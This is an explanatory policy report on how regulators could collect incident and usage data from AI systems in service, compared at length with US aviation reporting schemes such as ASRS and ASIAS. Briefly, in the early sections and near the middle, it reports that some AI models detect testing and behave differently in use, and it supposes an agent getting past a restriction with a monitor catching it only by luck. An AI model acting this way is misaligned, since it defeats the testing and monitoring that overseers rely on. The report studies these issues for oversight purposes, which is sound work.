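# Regulator Access to Incident and Usage Data from AI Systems in Service

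## What a regulator can learn from a system in service

Aircraft and new drugs must pass an official review before the public can use them. Regulators keep collecting information once these products are in use, and vehicle regulators do much the same for cars. They receive reports of crashes and side effects, and can sometimes also find out how many flights, patients or miles there were in total. Such reporting is newer for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain serious incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no such requirement anywhere else as of May 2026.

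An incident is an event in which a system in service caused harm or broke a limit on its behaviour. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Lawmakers draw the line between the two in different places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's also includes some events that only raise the risk of harm. Usage data record who uses a system, how much, for what purposes and with what permissions, whether or not anything went wrong. A regulator often has more than one company to ask, because a developer makes the model and a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, puts it to use.

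### Why a review before launch leaves gaps

Controlled testing misses rare failures mostly because it covers too few sessions. Suppose a system goes badly wrong once in a million sessions. A tester who runs 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, and would need roughly three million sessions for a 95% chance. Over 40 million sessions in service, the same fault would turn up about 40 times. Testers can improve their odds by looking for failures they already suspect, but that does little to find the ones nobody has thought of. AI makes the sampling problem worse because a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count this among the main limits of testing in a controlled setting.

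People also use a system in ways its testers did not expect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists several ways that use can differ from testing: the data a system receives drift away from the developer's test data, users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and new uses appear after release. The paper gives Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example.

The system also changes, so a review of one version may be a poor guide to the next. At workshops that NIST held in 2025, participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features in AI products they already ran.

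An AI model usually runs alongside servers, filters and software tools. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) write in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that adding tools can expand what a system can do in ways that are hard to predict. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, such as browsing the web or running code. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), many of the risks from agents become apparent only in the particular setting where the agents are deployed, and keep changing as the agents adapt.

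Another gap has no close parallel in drugs or aircraft. Rao and colleagues report that some AI models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, a regulator learns less from more testing of the same kind than it might expect.

It is not obvious when an AI system enters service. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model inside its own company, often long before release. It also argues that many of these risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had an interest in this argument because it was then preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies. The point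 about timing still holds, since a regulator that collects data only from public release onward will miss whatever happened earlier.

### Kinds of data

Regulators still need the review as well as data from service, because the data arrive too late to protect the first person harmed. How much a regulator learns from the data depends a good deal on their form.

Mandatory incident reports are the most familiar way for a regulator to learn about a system in service. A law or regulation defines the event, names the company that must report it and sets a deadline. The reports omit events that fall outside the definition or that the company failed to notice, and companies may not comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, cites evidence of low reporting rates for adverse vaccine reactions even where reporting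 is compulsory. It recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made the useful reports hard to find.

Voluntary confidential reports come from individuals, typically a pilot or a technician who saw something go wrong or nearly go wrong. People send them because they are promised some protection. The body that receives the report may remove details that would identify the person or company it concerns (de-identification), or a safe harbour rule may limit the penalties a reporter faces for what the report contains. These reports are good for finding near misses but bad for measuring how common a problem is, because their number depends on how many people choose to report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

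Routine operating records, such as an aircraft's flight data or the log of every action an AI agent took and its permissions at the time, are collected whether or not anyone thinks there was a problem. Analysts can search them for events that nobody reported, and US airlines already pool flight data for this purpose. These records are also the most intrusive kind of data, because an AI log may contain whatever the user typed. They do not replace human witnesses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

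Aggregate usage data are counts and rates over many users or events, without individual records. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by asking for the number of users, the volume of requests by industry and region, and the number of requests a company declined or accounts it closed. They warn that a company that must publish these last figures has a reason to detect less misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have released some high-level anonymised statistics, but that disclosure is limited overall. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 large AI developers for openness. The developers averaged 15% on downstream impact, which covers how people use the models and with what effects. This was their lowest average in any area.

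Finally, a regulator may be able to require a company to answer specific questions. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the national statistics office can compel businesses to fill in surveys. This is the most flexible route because the regulator chooses the subject, but it also requires the most from its staff, who have to know enough to ask a good question. The clue that prompts the question will usually have come from one of the other kinds of data.

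### Why a count needs exposure

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as flights, patients, miles or sessions. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Suppose an AI service had 12 incidents in 40 million sessions last year and 20 in 100 million this year. The count rose by two thirds, but the rate fell by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20 per million sessions. An analyst can use the count to judge total harm and the rate to judge whether the service is getting safer to use.

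Even the rate needs care. With numbers this small, luck plays a part: if the true rate had not changed at all, chance would still put 12 or more of the 32 incidents in the first year about 18% of the time. Reporting is the larger worry. As Mengesha and colleagues put it, a raw count mixes up three things, which can be written as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that someone reports

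Suppose the company reported every incident last year but only half of them this year. The 20 incidents it reported this year would then represent 40 actual incidents, or 0.40 per million sessions, and the service would have become more dangerous. A regulator with only the reports and session totals could not tell. The choice of unit also matters, since a session could be a single question or an agent working unattended all night.

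Figures for real systems are much harder to get. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm included a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Public incident databases were little help. One of them, which the OECD compiles from news reports, contained only one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 once the researchers had removed duplicates and composite stories. They estimated that 2.4 million conversations went wrong in this way in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The gap between the database and the estimate is not simply under-reporting, because a news report of a death is not the same thing as a bad reply. Over the same period, the relevant conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33% even though the number rose by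 a factor of about 1.7.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on figures OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it also reported how often its various models replied in the desired way. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and users were like OpenAI's. Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot as of May 2026. A simulation of the uncertainties gave 58.6% weight to the finding that use grew while harm per conversation fell, 31.6% to no clear finding, and 9.8% to both getting worse. This is a respectable result from public sources, but a regulator with access to the companies' own counts could do far better with the same method.

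Deliberate misuse is a harder case, and access to usage data would solve only part of the problem. Attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported, so there is no obvious denominator for calculating a rate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Whether a regulator can calculate an incident rate depends on the rules for both incident and usage data. Four questions are enough to compare sets of rules, whether they cover pilots, drug makers or AI companies.

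1. **Who must send what?** The duty may fall on the developer, the deployer or the person who saw the event, and it may cover incidents alone or exposure as well.
2. **Who holds it?** The data may sit with the regulator, with the company, or with a trusted third party, a body that is neither of the two and keeps the data for both. NASA, the US space agency, does this for the confidential reports that pilots and crews send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Or the data may stay where they are and the regulator sends a distributed query: the analysis travels to each holder and only summary results come back.
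3. **Who may see it?** Other agencies, competitors, researchers and the public may all have a claim, and they may get the full record, a de-identified one or only the totals.
4. **What may it be used for?** Some regimes exist so that everyone can learn from a failure, others so that someone answers for it, and a few attempt both.

The second question is hard to answer for AI. Stein and colleagues describe how usage data spread along the supply chain to both the company that builds an application and the host that runs the model on its servers, though customers often expect the host not to access the data. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy at home, and a regulator may have no data holder to approach.

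The answers also affect one another. A technician who expects a report to lead to a fine has good reason not to write it, so a rule about how reports are used can affect how much gets reported. Bommasani and colleagues set out four similar design choices for AI (which events, what information, who reports, who receives it). Their list omits how the data is used, although they include safe harbours among their remedies for under-reporting.

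### A continuous AI supervisor

Continuous supervision is oversight that lasts as long as a system is in use. A continuous AI supervisor would be a public body that routinely receives incident reports and exposure figures from developers and deployers, can question them and inspect their records, and can order a change or a halt when it finds trouble. No public body appears to have held all of these powers by late 2026. Existing arrangements were private and voluntary. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Jacob Charnock, Sophie Williams and colleagues, recommends that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In November 2026 OpenAI named four such assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI can approve their team members and choose which staff they speak to, according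 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will mostly examine models in training, unreleased models and the company's internal safeguards, so even with fuller access they would learn little about how the public uses the products already on sale.

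## Confidential reports from pilots and crews in the United States

Since 1976, people who work in US aviation have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, provides most of the money. The system grew out of a crash much like one that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided six weeks earlier.

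### The crash of TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud when it hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the FAA (2022) keeps a copy of its report online. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were still at 7,000 feet and had given them no altitude limit. The captain took this to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that applied only much closer to the airport. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the approach, but after discussing it with his crew he decided that 1,800 feet was still correct.

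In October a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and landed safely. The crew reported it because United had recently begun to accept anonymous reports and had promised not to punish pilots who made them. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and came to believe that controllers would handle this clearance differently in future. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. United decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a reminder only to its own crews, so TWA's pilots did not receive it.

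NASA usually describes this as a case of a warning that stayed inside one company, but according to the NTSB's report, TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". Other witnesses told the NTSB that people had kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. A confidential reporting system could address that fear, but it could not make the FAA act on a warning it already had.

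### Why NASA runs the system

The FAA started its own reporting scheme in spring 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust partly to an earlier study of near collisions, for which pilots believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew reporters' immunity after about a year, then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme.

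The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. Organisations representing pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the new system once the FAA had made some changes, including removing airline names and aircraft models from the database. The number of reports rose about tenfold. The 1975 scheme had already offered to waive penalties, so the move to NASA probably explains much of the rise. However, the organisations began supporting the system at about the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects.

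At first, a single report extended the waiver to everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He complained that at least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, answered that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

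They settled on a narrower waiver that covered only the person who filed and excluded anyone the FAA had already found in violation. Eisenbraun expected some people to stop reporting. Some may have, but the number of reports NASA received rose from about 400 a month at the start to about 8,800 a month in 2023. Online filing and changes in air traffic also affect that comparison, so it shows only that the system survived the narrower terms.

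### What happens to one report

Suppose a captain taxis towards a closed stretch of pavement in heavy rain because she cannot make out the painted markings, and stops in time. She reports this on a form, almost certainly online, and enters her name and contact details in a section at the top called the identification strip.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, some of them retired. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the captain's name attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA, also with her name. Her report describes neither, so it stays with NASA.

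If the analysts see a hazard that needs fixing, they send an alert without identifying details to whoever has the authority to act. NASA cannot order a correction. In 2023 it sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

The analysts also combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which reports to study in detail. An analyst may phone the captain to clarify something, so NASA does not remove her name immediately. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters. After any call, NASA sends the strip back to her with a time stamp, keeps no copy, and deletes anything in the text that could identify her or others. After a final check, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original.

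In an early case from Las Vegas, the system caught a hazard much like the one that brought down TWA 514. A controller told a pilot flying on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, and the pilot had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of this kind from the area. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

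### The terms of the protection

An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the agency from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or for anything that would identify the people in them.

The FAA may still hear about the event from someone else, such as a controller, and open a case. A waiver then limits the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. The agency can record that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

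- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules or the aviation statute in the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The time-stamped strip is the pilot's proof of filing. Filing a report does not use up the waiver, so pilots can file as many as they like. According to AINonline's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007), the five-year restriction on the waiver begins only when the FAA finds a violation.

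The waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because it rests on an advisory circular, a guidance document that the FAA itself says lacks the force of law. Reporters have to trust the FAA to keep its policy, and the 1979 dispute shows that the agency can try to change it. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

### Reports inside an airline

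Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), set up by agreement with the employees' union and the FAA. Employees report to the company, and representatives of the three parties review each report together. The FAA gives limited immunity here too. The main difference from ASRS is that the FAA helps decide what to do about each report, and the airline hears about problems directly and can change its training and procedures.

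NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s, compares the two approaches and argues for NASA's own system. It argues that fear of legal liability can distort a company's inquiry, that employees may not be fully open, and that a company may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad. Unless the company shares what it learns, other airlines also miss the warning, as TWA did in 1974. NASA has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the point about sharing is hard to dispute. Most ASAP programmes already supported sharing their reports with ASRS when NASA wrote the paper, and airlines can now send them electronically. Airlines also pool ASAP reports with flight data in a national programme called ASIAS.

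### What the numbers can show

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

Report counts do not measure how dangerous flying is, because the reports contain no exposure figures, such as hours flown, and nobody knows what share of incidents people report. The count fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline industry.

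Counts of ASAP reports are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports to a programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the January figure, that flying may have become safer, or that fewer people may have been bothering to report.

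The mix of reporters can change too. Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of ASRS reports in the late 1970s, but 3% (266 of 8,846) in February 2026. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme with its own protections, which probably accounts for much of the fall. Someone using ASRS to track controllers' mistakes over that period could wrongly conclude that those mistakes had almost disappeared.

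NASA says that it does not verify the reports and warns that they are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. A report can still explain how someone came to make a mistake, and one careful report may be enough to get a wrong chart corrected. NASA accepts that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Who would report an AI incident?

People who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have often made the mistake themselves. The FAA can suspend their licences and may hear of the event from somebody else, so the waiver of penalties gives them a reason to report. After an AI incident, the developer or deployer usually holds the records, and a regulator may have no other way to find out. A promise of lighter penalties gives a company little reason to report if it expects never to be caught. The promise would work better alongside a duty to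 report, or a separate source of data that made discovery likely.

The rule on deliberate acts also fits companies poorly. A pilot who misreads a chart has made a mistake, but a company that releases a model with a known weakness, hoping its filters will hold, has acted deliberately, and it is not obvious that a waiver should cover the result. Proposals for liability relief for AI firms raise this problem, and they protect the company rather than the person who noticed the fault.

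The closest equivalent to the pilot is probably a licensed professional who uses AI at work. If a doctor accepted a wrong dose from an AI tool and caught the error before the patient took the drug, her licensing board could offer her nearly the same terms as the FAA offers a pilot. Hospitals have already borrowed from the ASRS model. Her report would explain how she came to trust the tool, but it might not explain why the tool was wrong.

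An engineer at an AI company may have seen an agent get past a restriction and a monitor catch it only by luck. Unlike a pilot, she has no licence to lose, and her main fear is likely to be dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. A regulator's waiver of penalties would not protect her from either. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protections for whistleblowers, which could limit what an employer does to her. But whistleblowers usually accuse their employer of wrongdoing, while most useful near-miss reports would come from people with no complaint to make. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) partly solves this because the employer agrees to the terms in advance, but it also relies on unions, which most AI developers' staff do not appear to have.

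Users are far more numerous, and most have nothing to fear from a regulator, so they need privacy and a short form more than immunity. Many will not notice a wrong answer, though, and few can tell a fault in the model from a fault in the product built on it. People affected by a system they never used, such as rejected loan applicants, may not know that AI was involved. ASRS accepts reports from anyone, but it depends mainly on trained people who can recognise that something has gone wrong.

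It would also be harder to hide who reported an AI incident. A pilot's account of a common mistake could have come from thousands of people, but only a few engineers may know about a particular failure in an unreleased model, so removing their names would not always be enough. NASA's system won the support of pilots' organisations partly by leaving out airline names and aircraft models. Leaving out the name of an AI model would protect reporters better, but other companies using that model would not know that the warning applied to them.

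## ASIAS and the pooling of airline flight data

Confidential reports cover only what people notice and choose to write about, but an airliner's recorders run on every flight. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled some of these recordings with safety reports and government radar data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA and the industry launched it together. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that manages a research centre for the agency, holds the data and analyses it.

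By 2007 fatal airline accidents had become too rare to reveal much about what might go wrong next. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, had spent ten years studying past accidents and agreeing on remedies. Over that decade the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83%, according to McCollum's MITRE article *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. To reduce the risk further, the partners needed data on flights that had landed safely.

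### What goes into the pool

Many airlines run a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) to collect and analyse the data their aircraft record in normal service. The data can show, for example, how fast an aircraft approached the runway and whether a cockpit alarm sounded. Each airline checks its own data for problems and can also send the data to ASIAS.

ASIAS also takes in airline employees' ASAP reports and air traffic controllers' reports under a similar scheme called ATSAP. Controllers must also report certain events, such as two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. The FAA adds radar tracks, and analysts can draw on weather records and recordings of radio conversations.

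According to MITRE, four airlines agreed to share data in October 2007, and 46 had done so by the programme's fifteenth anniversary, covering over 99% of US airline operations. The history on the ASIAS website says that seven airlines signed agreements at the start, while an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) gives eleven. The counts probably differ because some airlines joined before they sent any data. The FAA (2020) told Congress that ASIAS had access to 500,000 safety reports and over 31 million flight records, up from fewer than one million flight records in 2007.

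The 99% figure describes the airlines that take part, and does not mean that ASIAS has recordings of 99% of flights. The audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT OIG, 2013), found that member airlines then accounted for 95% of operations, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41%. Some members had no FOQA programme, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. ASIAS had no recordings from some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. Coverage has very likely improved since then, but the share of airlines taking part does not show by how much.

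### How analysts join the records of one flight

Suppose a jet's terrain alarm sounds on approach to an airport in the hills. The airline's flight recording includes the alarm, an ASAP report contains the pilot's complaint, FAA radar data show the route, and a weather record shows the cloud. An analyst with only one of these sources would struggle to tell whether the alarm was right.

ASIAS calls the joining of these records "fusion". The FAA's report to Congress and the 2013 audit describe it roughly as follows:

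1. The airline removes details that identify the crew and the company before it submits its data.
2. When the data arrive, ASIAS removes identifiers that are unique to the flight, such as the aircraft's tail number. It encrypts and removes flight-specific information before fusion.
3. Software joins radar data from the departure, the cruise and the arrival into a single track.
4. Analysts line up the flight recording, the written reports and the weather along that track.
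5. They do the same for many flights and release totals and rates that identify no airline.

Steps 2 and 4 are in tension because analysts cannot join two records without some way of telling that they concern the same flight. The FAA does not explain how it handles this. One common method is to replace each flight's identity with a scrambled code that a computer can match across records but nobody can read. Airlines can also log in and compare their own figures with the average, so the system must keep some link between an airline and its data.

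Airlines took years to accept data fusion. At first they would supply data only if the recordings stayed on servers in their own data centres, so the analysis had to run there, as it does in the distributed queries used for drug safety. The FAA found this inefficient, and the airlines agreed to central storage once they trusted the programme more. They did not agree to the fusion of data on individual flights until 2015, eight years after the programme began. In 2020 the FAA still described the merging as manual and laborious.

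In an early ASIAS study, pilots in northern California were receiving terrain warnings that they thought were wrong or overcautious, which could teach them to ignore a real one. ASIAS found the same problem in other places, and the industry adopted three safety measures. In Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS supplied analysis to a team from the FAA and industry, which angled one of the approach paths in 2022. According to the programme, this ended a decade of work on the problem.

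ASIAS's overall effect is harder to judge. The 2013 audit credited its confidential data with 5 of the 76 safety measures that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had identified since 2007. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA credited the programme with helping to produce 16 major initiatives. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how many accidents the measures prevented.

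### The terms on which airlines share their data

MITRE acts as a trusted third party. Participants sign an agreement with MITRE on how it will collect, store, use and share their data. Each company still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can view that data directly.

The FAA cannot search the airlines' recordings whenever it has a concern. For most of the programme's life, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, the airlines, the manufacturers and the unions had to approve every study. The board also decided who would receive the results, which often went to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. In 2024 the programme became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, another joint body, which ASIAS now describes as responsible for protecting participants' trust. The main rule is still that participants may use the data only to find and reduce safety problems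 across the system, never to punish anyone.

Congress has added legal protection for safety information that companies and people volunteer. Under 49 U.S.C. 40123, the FAA may not disclose this information if its administrator finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering it, that the information helps the agency do its safety work, and that withholding it fits the agency's safety duties. The FAA implements the statute through 14 CFR Part 193, which covers ASAP reports.

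These terms also apply to crash investigators. A 2012 agreement with the ASIAS board allows the NTSB to request only information related to specific accidents involving US airlines. The board must approve each request, and it must also agree before the NTSB publishes anything it receives. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's report on the crash, describes these limits.

### What the FAA's inspectors could see

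In 2009 a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed in New York State. The NTSB found that Colgan had no working FOQA programme and might have benefited from other airlines' data on the same type of aircraft. Congress then told the inspector general to examine whether ASIAS could help the FAA inspectors who oversee airlines.

The 2013 audit found that most FAA inspectors never saw the confidential data in ASIAS. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access to it, mainly for members of the programme's own committees. An airline could choose to show an inspector its own voluntary reports, but the inspector still could not tell whether other airlines had the same trouble. The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that access to national trends would improve oversight. People usually say yes to more data, so the survey is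 weak evidence that this access would have made flying safer.

The FAA replied that it had never intended to use the confidential data for surveillance of airlines, and argued that ASIAS depended on companies volunteering information that had historically been unavailable to the agency. The Washington Times (2013) reported FAA official H. Clayton Foushee's view that secrecy was necessary to get airlines to hand the information over. The early history supports his view, since airlines at first refused to let their recordings leave their own data centres, and participation is voluntary.

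However, the auditors had asked only that inspectors see national trends with the identifying details removed, not the airlines' records. The FAA accepted all four of their recommendations. It had made a similar promise in 2009, with a target of December 2010 that it had then moved to December 2015. When DOT OIG (2021) looked again, the inspectors still had no access to national trends that could improve their oversight.

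Secrecy may explain some of the delay in producing the figures, because a trend for an aircraft type that only two airlines fly comes close to naming them. But the figures name nobody, so secrecy is a poor explanation for a delay this long. The FAA also said that analysing the data was laborious, and in 2013 its offices disagreed about who could give trends to inspectors. The office that would have written the inspection guidance said it could not do its job without the data, while ASIAS officials said they could not give it direct access.

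The 2021 audit also found that the FAA had no robust way to prioritise requests for analysis and did not expect to build in full predictive abilities until 2025. The FAA again agreed to act. The programme started to develop and introduce a modernised system in 2025, according to its own history. Speed was still a problem for PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, which told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear on the ASIAS dashboards.

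### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a published helicopter route with an altitude limit of 200 feet in that area. The jet's crew had agreed to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, whose approach path crosses the river above the route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to that runway, and the gap would be smaller further out over the water. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

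One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners. He relied on the helicopter's crew to keep clear of the jet by sight, a practice known as visual separation, and they told him twice that they could see it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), in which the NTSB's chair addressed Congress, describes what the crew missed on the radio. They did not receive the word "circling", which would have let them know that the jet was turning towards runway 33. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key, which blocked the important words.

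The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, failing to review routes and available data regularly, and ignoring recommendations to reduce the risk. It also listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

### What the records showed and who had them

After the crash, the NTSB asked each organisation what records it had of close encounters near the airport. Some events may appear in more than one source, so the rows cannot be added together.

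| Source | What it had on record near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flight recordings (FOQA) | 78 instructions to climb or descend and 5,328 milder alerts caused by helicopters, 2021–2024 | Each airline for its own flights; ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | 85 on close calls with helicopters, February 2020–October 2024 | Airlines; ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | 26 on such close calls, January 2011–August 2023 | FAA air traffic branch; ASIAS |
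| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 on such close calls, March 2013–March 2024 | FAA air traffic branch; ASIAS |
| ARIA, an FAA tool that screens radar data for risky encounters | 874 encounters flagged for review, June 2022–May 2025 | FAA air traffic branch; ASIAS |
| PDARS, an FAA system that reconstructs flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018–February 2025 | FAA air traffic branch |
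| FAA near-collision database | 30 reports, January 1987–March 2021 | Public, but the FAA stopped adding to it in 2021 |
| NASA's confidential reports (ASRS) | 33 on close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, 1988–2024 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019–February 2025 | Army |

In the days and weeks after the crash, ASIAS also gave the NTSB a count of close encounters from radar data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 of the 944,179 airline operations in that period. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

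Pilots may have followed the rules in many of the 15,214 encounters, because they normally agreed to keep clear by sight at this airport and radar data do not show when they had done so. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They happened about twice a month, and in every case the airliner was arriving.

The FAA's air traffic branch, which runs the control towers, had the best evidence about the route. Its PDARS system covered 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the crash site, from January 2024 to the end of January 2025. About half (260) went above the altitude limit at some point. The FAA didn't need any airline's permission to look at this data because it came from the agency's own surveillance.

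The public reports to NASA were few but described much of the danger. One pilot approaching runway 33 said a helicopter's crew had confirmed seeing his aircraft and then appeared to turn directly into its path. Controllers wrote about the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, and others reported helicopters flying too high. In April 2024 a pilot who had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter suggested better separation between airliners and the helicopters on the river.

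### Why nobody acted

Before the crash, the FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS both monitored airports for signs of collision risk, but neither had flagged this one. Their analyses combined all the traffic at each airport and had no separate figures for helicopters.

One important measure also did not cover the place where the aircraft collided. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Near the airport, the system gave 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. But the system does not give instructions below 900 feet, and airliners cross the river well below that height, so an analyst counting instructions would miss the most dangerous encounters. The milder alerts still work at lower altitudes, but about half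 of the airliners using the airport did not record them for FOQA. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges further from the runways.

The radar data did not have this gap, and ASIAS had access to them. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely combine the distances in ARIA or PDARS to look for patterns. ARIA scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging, and sends the riskiest to a team that reviews them one at a time. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding patterns across many encounters, but stopped it after three months to revise it. When the NTSB finished its report, the FAA was using the process only in limited areas and had no date for introducing it nationally.

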